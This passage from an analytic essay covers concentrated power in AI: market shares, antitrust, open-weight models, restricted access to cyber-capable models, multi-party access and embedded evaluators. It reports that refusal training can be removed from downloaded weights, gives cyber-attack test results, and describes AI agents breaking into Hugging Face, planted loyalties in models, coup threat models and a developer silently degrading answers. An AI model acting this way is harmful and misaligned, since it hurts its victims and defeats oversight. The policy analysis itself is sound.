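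Compute and investment are much more concentrated. In 2023 three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics chips, the main kind used in AI. These shares are old, and Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia. But in the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia earned $89 billion in revenue from data centres (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, Fortune, 2026). At that rate its revenue is more than twice that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. The OECD brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, and after the first quarter four of them alone planned to spend about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

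Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They admit that a company that gained market power elsewhere in the supply chain could collect the gains that competition had taken from AI developers. Nvidia's results suggest this is already happening to some extent.

### Rivals that own parts of each other

A count of companies is also misleading if they share owners. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and so has Alphabet, which makes Gemini. In October 2024 OpenAI asked its new investors, including Nvidia, not to fund rivals such as Anthropic. But Amazon, already an Anthropic investor, joined OpenAI's funding round in February 2026.

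On 2023 revenue figures, measured concentration nearly doubles if OpenAI and Microsoft count as one company. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. If OpenAI, Microsoft and Google count as three companies, with shares of 39%, 30% and 7%, the total is 2,470, about what four equal companies would produce. If OpenAI and Microsoft count as one, it is 4,810, about what two equal companies would produce. The many small companies in the remaining 24% change these totals only slightly. Neither count is quite right, because Microsoft and OpenAI are connected but have often quarrelled.

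A partial stake in a rival weakens competition even when it doesn't give the owner control. Suppose a cloud company sells its own AI model, owns 15% of a rival developer and rents computers to it. If a customer who brings in $100 of profit switches to the rival, and the rival makes the same profit, the cloud company's share is $15. It might earn another $30 from renting out the computers. It therefore loses only $55, so it has less reason to cut prices or improve its model to keep the customer.

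Marciniak points out that even when several models are on sale, they may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A hospital that kept a second model in reserve could lose both if that company failed or cut them off.

### Who earns the income if machines do the work

Strong competition would not necessarily spread the income from AI widely, but Goldstein and Salib suggest that wealth inequality could still fall, because most of the benefit would go to customers instead of the AI companies' shareholders. They describe a possible 2045 in which the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year and four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1%, about the same as an American grocery store's, so each makes $100 billion in profit.

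Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect inequality to rise even without monopolies. Capital means everything productive other than labour, such as machines, buildings and software. In rich countries, its owners have historically received 20% to 40% of all income. As machines become more plentiful, each extra one is worth less because there are too few workers to use it, and wages rise. This has limited how far the rich could pull ahead by saving more. If robots and AI can do all the work, extra machines remain useful without workers, and the capital owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

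Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily machines replace workers. In a standard model, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^((*σ*−1)/*σ*), where *K*/*L* is capital per worker. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If *σ* is 0.5, so that machines mostly need workers, capital's share falls to about 0.5%. If *σ* is 2, it rises to 83%.

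Trammell and Patel accept that *σ* has been low in the past, citing a review of 77 studies that found strong evidence of this for the United States. Their forecast therefore depends on AI breaking a well-established pattern, which full automation would do almost by definition. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, distinguishes their claim that labour's share will fall to zero from their further claim, which need not follow, that a global, progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

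Goldstein and Salib's optimism depends on customers having money to spend. If people still earn wages, cheap AI lets those wages buy more. If they don't, most of the gains go to people who own something else, such as land, chips or shares in the businesses that use AI. Ownership is very unequal. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

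More competition between AI companies would do little about this. A thousand small developers could have the same wealthy investors as four large ones.

### A small market share and a great deal of power

Goldstein and Salib describe the four companies in their 2045 scenario as "immensely powerful", even though their profits would be thin. Each would do about 1.5% of the world's economic activity. Competition would limit what they charged, because customers could leave, but not how each company used its own model, for example to design weapons or influence an election. Rivals could expose such a plan or sell the victims equally good defences, but only if they learned of it in time and chose to act.

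A monopolist can also have less power than its market share suggests. In many places, the company that owns the electricity grid has no competitor, but a regulator sets its prices and requires it to serve everyone. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. Their proposals include similar rules and public alternatives to private AI. Goldstein and Salib object that a regulator would have to judge which technical approaches were promising when leading experts disagree. They favor doing nothing for now, because the hope of a temporary monopoly gives companies a reason to innovate.

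That is a reasonable objection to regulating prices and quality, but not to requiring a company to let inspectors in or to serve a political opponent. A larger difficulty is that the regulator has to be stronger than the company. A company might use a superintelligence to outwit its inspectors, which a grid owner can't do with its cables.

### What competition law can reach

American antitrust law forbids certain ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, but it allows a company to win one by having a better product. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* applies three antitrust doctrines to AI. A chip maker that refused to supply a developer might face a refusal-to-deal claim, though courts usually let companies choose their customers. A developer that paid phone makers to carry no other assistant could face an exclusive-dealing claim, and a software company that made customers take its AI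 with its office programs could face a tying claim. The article also proposes changing the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, and, as a last resort, nationalising the supply of compute.

So far, authorities have mostly studied these arrangements. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust agency, reported on the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. That March, the British competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI's policy but had not gained control. The French authority has consulted on AI assistants,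 including their integration into large technology companies' products, and ICLE, a law and economics research centre, submitted comments.

The strongest action came from an older case about Google's search engine. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In September the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. Under the ruling, phone makers remain free to offer other assistants, and Google can keep its investment in Anthropic, a direct rival.

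Companies can also gain many of the benefits of a takeover without buying the other company. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and agreed to pay Inflection $650 million for a licence. Authorities took an interest because the deal resembled an acquisition.

Breaking up a company, the most drastic remedy in competition law, would work differently for AI than it did for oil. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, each successor company got some of the refineries and pipelines. If a court split Larch in two and gave both halves a copy of the weights, each could do almost everything the old company had done, though with fewer computers. Customers would have a choice of supplier, and neither half could easily raise prices. But two boards would now control the system, and the founder's shares would let her choose both unless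 the court also made her sell.

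## 2025 and 2026: open weights and publicly funded models

A court would have to force Larch to share its weights, but some developers publish theirs voluntarily. Anyone may download and run such an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Users get permission to use the model and day-to-day control of their copy, but no shares in the developer or votes on its board.

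### What a release hands over

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described the tradeoffs of releasing a model's weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, though someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

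If Larch published its model, the defence ministry could keep using it after Larch ended the contract, provided the ministry had enough compute. The ministry could also search the model for hidden behaviour, but it would not have the training data, which helped researchers most when they looked for planted loyalties. The founder would still choose the board. The engineers would probably be training the next model already, and Larch could keep that one private.

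### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta was the best-known publisher of weights in the early years, with OPT-175B in 2022 and the Llama series from 2023. These models were far behind the leaders. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 appeared only about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up.

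Chinese companies then took the lead in open weights. CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, reviewed a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025 and found a growing number of Chinese developers at the global open-weight frontier. American companies became more selective about which models they released openly. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed, and in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as a hosted service.

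Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.56 terabytes. According to Interconnected, a technology blog, the licence requires a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement before selling Kimi K3 as a cloud service, and almost every cloud platform is above that limit. Moonshot can't switch off anyone's copy, but it can negotiate terms with the cloud companies that serve customers who lack the hardware to run the model themselves.

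That hardware is expensive. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them, and the model needs more memory to work on a request. Commenters on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page disagreed about the price. One guessed that 35 H100s would cost $875,000 to $1.4 million, which works out to $500,000 to $800,000 for 20. Another guessed that a cluster of small desktop machines could run the model for a little over $100,000. The cloud company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) and has published no minimum. Lambda, another cloud company, served the model on 16.

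A university, a medium-sized business or a criminal gang could afford this, though few households could. But a large AI workforce requires far more chips than a single copy. If a copy needs 16 chips, a university with 64 chips can run four copies, and a company with a million chips can run 62,500. Bostrom had warned in 2017 that when algorithms are free, who benefits most depends on compute.

### How far behind the open models are

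Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of ability to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six under a stricter standard that required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

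For example, Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of Kimi K3, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was already five months old, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test.

The four-month lag is probably an underestimate. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to go from one to the other. Epoch AI also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to score well on public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months up to October 2025, so the new figure is not evidence that open models were catching up overall.

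For a while, open-weight models seemed to be catching up with closed ones in cyberattacks. AISI found that the best open-weight models of spring 2026 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, where AISI had fewer tests and less confidence. Open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

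Kimi K3 was better at attacks than GLM-5.2 but still far from the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, through which the model gained full control | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

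Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this is evidence only that the model could attack small, badly protected businesses. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal using the public versions might therefore find a smaller difference between the models than the table suggests.

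By 16 October 2026 the best open model for cyberattacks was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap had widened again.

### What a few months are worth

Most customers would hardly notice a four-month lag. If Larch cut off a hospital in September, the hospital could switch to an open model about as good as the one Larch had sold it in May. That possibility limits what Larch can charge or demand, even if the hospital never switches.

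The same lag can matter enormously when AI is improving quickly. The table applies Bostrom's doubling formula to two leads. Epoch can measure only the lag behind models that companies have released. The last column assumes that the leader also uses each model privately for three months before releasing it:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead | With a seven-month lead |
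|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| One month | 16 times | 128 times |

The lag might also grow. Some followers rely on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the leader stopped selling access to its best system, these followers would have no new answers from it to train on. Open weights would then do the least to disperse power when one company or government was pulling ahead of everyone else.

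AISI sees the lag as useful because it gives people with access to the best closed models time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download the same abilities. A short lag leaves less time to prepare for an attack by someone with a downloaded model, but it is better if the main danger is concentrated power.

### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned this trade-off into a political dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing American research through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, The Decoder reports. Some officials were reportedly considering whether to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

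On 24 July a group of companies published a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. PPC Land, a marketing news site, initially counted 77 signatory organisations. The Next Web reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed that Friday and that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues for openness partly in terms of power. It says that open weights create competition among developers, clouds and chip makers, keep customers from getting locked in to one supplier, and stop a few closed models from becoming single points of failure. It admits that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published and that altered copies are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers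 will find more flaws than one company would. It asks the government to pay for compute and shared training data for start-ups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter. Amodei gave his reasons in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using the models would not stop criminals or the Chinese army from using them. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

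He proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In his view, the tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source". The investor Bill Gurley thought the company was protecting its business. Anthropic sells closed models, and limits on chips and distillation would hurt some of its cheapest rivals. But the signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, cloud companies rent out computers to run them on, and start-ups want free models to build on. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, and the letter did not commit them to publishing anything.

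A month later, Altman said he feared that a handful of companies or people might control AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). OpenAI's most powerful models were still closed at the time.

### Misuse and concentrated power

The best evidence that open models can cause harm came after the letter. On 29 October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had signed the letter. The study shows that an open model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous, because many targets run software that lacks the latest security fixes.

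Browser makers could respond by shipping fixes faster, but Amodei doubts that a similar response would work against biological attacks. In his post, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He does not present this as a finding, and the claim is hard to test safely.

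An incident in July supports the power argument. Agents running on a closed model from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. However, Hugging Face earns its money from open models and was better prepared than most victims would be. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

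Evidence also comes from how closed developers use their control. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the model's answers for users who appeared to be training a competing AI. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. A developer can't worsen a downloaded model in this way, although the model may contain hidden flaws from the start.

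Neither argument supports treating every model alike. Publishing a model that can summarise documents but can't plan a serious attack spreads useful abilities at little risk. The hard cases are models strong enough to help someone resist a powerful company or government, for example by finding flaws in its weapons or computer networks, because those abilities are also the most dangerous to publish. A rule that let developers publish only safe models would therefore protect customers from high prices and sudden cut-offs, but leave the strongest tools with a few developers and whoever they chose to serve.

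Openness also doesn't help with a model that nobody publishes. Amodei most fears an authoritarian state that trains a system in secret and gives it only to its army and secret police. The same problem arises with a company that keeps its best model for internal use, or a democratic government with a secret project. Open models also depend on a few developers, who could stop publishing at any time. Many of these developers are Chinese and subject to their government's orders.

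Mandatory testing before release seems the most promising compromise, since the letter asks for protections against "demonstrated harms". But a regulator friendly to closed developers could set the pass mark so high that few open models passed. The White House's voluntary scheme reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and, according to The Next Web, reportedly does not cover open ones.

### Public models and public computers

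Public AI would make the supply of open models less dependent on companies' interests. In an interview with the American magazine Mother Jones, B Cavello of the Aspen Institute defined public AI by public access, public accountability, and funding that treats AI as lasting infrastructure. Cavello wants it to resemble electricity, where a reliable utility must serve everyone and private businesses innovate alongside it.

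Switzerland has built one of the most complete examples of a publicly funded open model. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check much more than they can with Kimi K3. They also excluded websites from the training data if the owners had objected to AI training.

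Apertus was not competitive with the best models of its day. Its performance was roughly that of Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024. A shortage of compute explains only part of the gap. Training a conventional language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the data. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch's estimates for some other models are:

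| Model | Developer | Training operations | Compared with Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 times |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | About 10 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | About 80 times |

Kimi K2.5, released five months after Apertus, was a far stronger model trained with about the same amount of computation. It uses only a small part of its network for each token, so it can be much larger without needing more computation. Moonshot, its developer, probably also had better training methods and fewer restrictions on data. A public project could therefore improve a lot without more chips if it could hire people with expertise in model design and training. It would probably also need many more chips to match GPT-5 or its successors.

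Most other public schemes pay for projects or computers instead of a single model. Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations, started in February 2025 with $400 million. Its AIPotluck initiative brings together builders of open-source AI to make the whole development process accessible. In the United States, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time, some of it donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A California law of September 2025 set up a group to design a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but provided no money to build it. By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers. It also plans larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

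Set against the roughly $725 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, or nearly $2 billion a day, these budgets are small:

| Scheme | Money | How quickly the four companies planned to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | $400 million at its launch | 5 hours |
| National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years, as a federal task force proposed in 2023 | 31 hours |
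| European gigafactories | €20 billion, as the European Commission announced in February 2025 | Less than two weeks |

The companies' money also pays for ordinary cloud services, so the difference in AI spending is smaller than the comparison suggests, but it is still large.

### Whether public AI restrains private power

Public AI can reduce dependence on private companies for much less money than matching them would take. A ministry that uses Apertus in its offices can't lose the model because a supplier has changed its terms. If Apertus is too weak for some task, the ministry can run Kimi K3 on a public computer. Either option makes a private supplier easier to replace and weakens its power to set conditions. This works only if the ministry has tried the alternative and kept enough computers and skilled staff to use it. Dependence may also shift to Nvidia, since most public clusters run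 on its chips.

Restraining a company that holds a superintelligence would be much harder. Apertus gives its users no right to inspect Larch's model, remove its directors or stop a training run. A public model could help defend against Larch's system only if it were nearly as capable, and on present budgets it won't be. Public compute can help indirectly by letting researchers develop better ways to inspect models, and AISI already uses open weights for safety research that closed models don't allow. But inspectors would still need a law giving them access to the company.

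Cavello suggests that governments could close the gap without a large public budget by requiring data centres to reserve 20% of their capacity for public use. If the four companies' spending plans are a fair guide, a fifth of their investment would be worth about $145 billion a year, far more than any of the schemes above. The companies would resist, and someone would have to decide which projects got the capacity. A government that controlled it could favour its supporters, or use it to build the national project that critics of state control fear.

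Konwinski instead proposes a research commons, where scientists from universities and companies would share frontier-scale computers and models. He wants public, philanthropic and corporate money for it, and hopes it will let the best researchers work at the frontier without joining one of a few secretive laboratories. His precedent is the internet, which grew on open protocols that no company owned. But copying a protocol costs almost nothing, whereas Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Open protocols also did not stop Google and Amazon, which built on them, from becoming very powerful.

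He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, and hopes that scarcity will push it towards ideas those laboratories overlook. OpenAI began with similar hopes but turned to investors within four years because donations could not pay for its computers. A research commons that wanted to stay at the frontier would face the same choice unless governments gave it far more than they have so far given public AI. Its independence would then depend on whether those governments could withdraw the money.

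## 2026: who may use the strongest models

Before 2026, anyone with a credit card could usually pay to use a leading developer's best closed model soon after its announcement. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it would offer only to organisations it chose. OpenAI and Google restricted access to some of their strongest systems later that year. These releases are a stricter form of the structured access OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

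### Claude Mythos and the systems that followed

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named 11 outside partners that would receive Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

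The safety case for this was strong. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but the ability was real, since the makers of OpenBSD and other programs had patched the flaws it described.

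Access then widened in stages, with one abrupt interruption:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's strongest models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, through Claude Fable 5, which blocks some cyber and biology requests; chosen organisations could use the less restricted Mythos 5 |
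| 12 June | No customers, after a US government order |
| Later | For Mythos 5, a set of US organisations, with the government's approval |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply and pass Anthropic's checks, at one of three levels of access |
| By November | Vetted security teams and life scientists, through Mythos 5.2; the public, through Fable 5.2 |

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), organizations could join the June group only if a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic and they met Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most members, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also gained access.

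By then OpenAI was vetting security researchers for access to a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. On 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's own risk framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a general version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted initial access, as 9to5Google and Business Today reported.

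### Choosing who gains

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with access might find flaws and build products that its competitors couldn't match. The first partners included some of the world's richest companies, and at least four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested or agreed to invest in Anthropic. Their software runs a large part of the world's computers, so their inclusion doesn't prove favouritism. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders can't check how well it applied its rule in June.

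The rule also favours large organisations. A water company with two million customers would probably not qualify, although it would benefit if its software supplier did. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the most advanced cyber tools. In June, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most one in a thousand of that number.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. In November, Anthropic was still choosing users through its own verification programmes.

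Governments can also decide who benefits from the strongest models. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. A European power company that relied on Mythos 5 therefore needed both Anthropic and the US government to keep allowing access.

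### The developer's head start

A developer can use each new system before anyone else. By 7 April, Anthropic's staff had spent weeks using Mythos Preview to find flaws, and the public received a model of the same class nine weeks after that date. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a critical cyber risk from Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers without releasing the model that wrote them. The gaps between first use and release are longer than these dates show, because developers rarely announce when they start using a model.

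A head start gives a developer a larger lead when progress is faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By Bostrom's formula, three months of private use puts the developer ahead by a factor of 1.7 if capability doubles every four months, and 2.8 if it doubles every two.

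The public may never get some abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that their scores differ only where Fable's safeguards intervene. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos scored 75.3%, so most scientists lose little. Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores for cybersecurity, where the safeguards matter most. Anthropic and its chosen partners thus keep the abilities most useful for attacking or defending computers.

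### Multi-party access

Multi-party access is the rule that several independent bodies can use or inspect the strongest AI systems, so that no one has sole access. Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access as one of the main causes of AI-enabled coups, but they weigh that danger against the spread of dangerous abilities. The risk of a coup is very high when only one group has such an ability, but giving it to everyone would also give it to terrorists and hostile states. Sharing it among a limited number of trusted parties reduces both risks. A developer could also withhold the ability from everyone, but then anyone who bypassed the safeguards would have it alone.

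How widely to share depends on the ability:

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Cyber | People who secure critical systems first, then a wider group |
| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors |
| Political and military strategy | Ideally the public; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

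Project Glasswing roughly follows the advice on cyber abilities. But Davidson and colleagues also want several parties to monitor the defenders, since someone who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of fixing it. By default, Anthropic requires Mythos customers to allow 30-day data retention so it can monitor their use for safety, but customers have no similar view of what Anthropic does with the model.

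Rival developers of about equal strength could provide part of the missing check by inspecting one another's systems and giving governments a choice of independent suppliers. Davidson and colleagues add that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

Overseers need strong models too. Suppose a legislature's oversight committee suspects that Larch, the invented AI company, used an unreleased model to break into a competitor's computers. Larch calls it an authorised security test and hands over 2 million pages of logs. The committee's 20 investigators can each read 200 pages a day, so reading the logs would take them 500 working days, or about two years. With a model as strong as Larch's, they could search the logs in a day or so and spend their time checking suspicious entries. They would then ask a court to order Larch to stop.

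| Who has such a model besides Larch | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Neither the committee nor the court | The investigation takes two years, and Larch has replaced the model by the time it ends |
| The committee only | The committee finds evidence within days, but the judge must choose between two technical accounts that nobody at the court can check |
| The court only | The judge could test the evidence, but the committee takes two years to produce any |
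| Both | The committee finds evidence within days, and the judge can test both accounts |

If Larch, the committee and the court all lacked the model, they would be in much the same position as companies, committees and courts today. But if the government had taken the model away from Larch, the committee could use it to search Larch's records for any breach of any law, and Larch's lawyers might be unable to respond in time. If only the court had the model, both sides would depend on a judge whose reasoning they couldn't check. An opposition party or a newspaper in Larch's place would face the same problems.

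Larch would also be a poor supplier for the committee. It could plant a loyalty in the model, read the committee's questions if it hosted the service, or cut off access. A rival's model would avoid most of these problems. The committee would still need enough compute to run many copies of the model, and the legal power to obtain the logs, because Larch might not hand them over.

### Evaluators inside the companies

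On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Outsiders had often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The tests also reveal little about how well a company monitors the AI it uses internally.

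Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. Anthropic disputed that this account described all of its talks, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

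Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the two arrangements with the clearest published terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they may see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
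| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture | Information that would be technically infeasible to share, create a security risk or expose intellectual property |
| What they may publish | Findings without Anthropic's approval, except for narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

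The terms for METR come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic gives new evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews its work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement is further from what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may interview. If another employee approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm information. He welcomed the choice of evaluators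 but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

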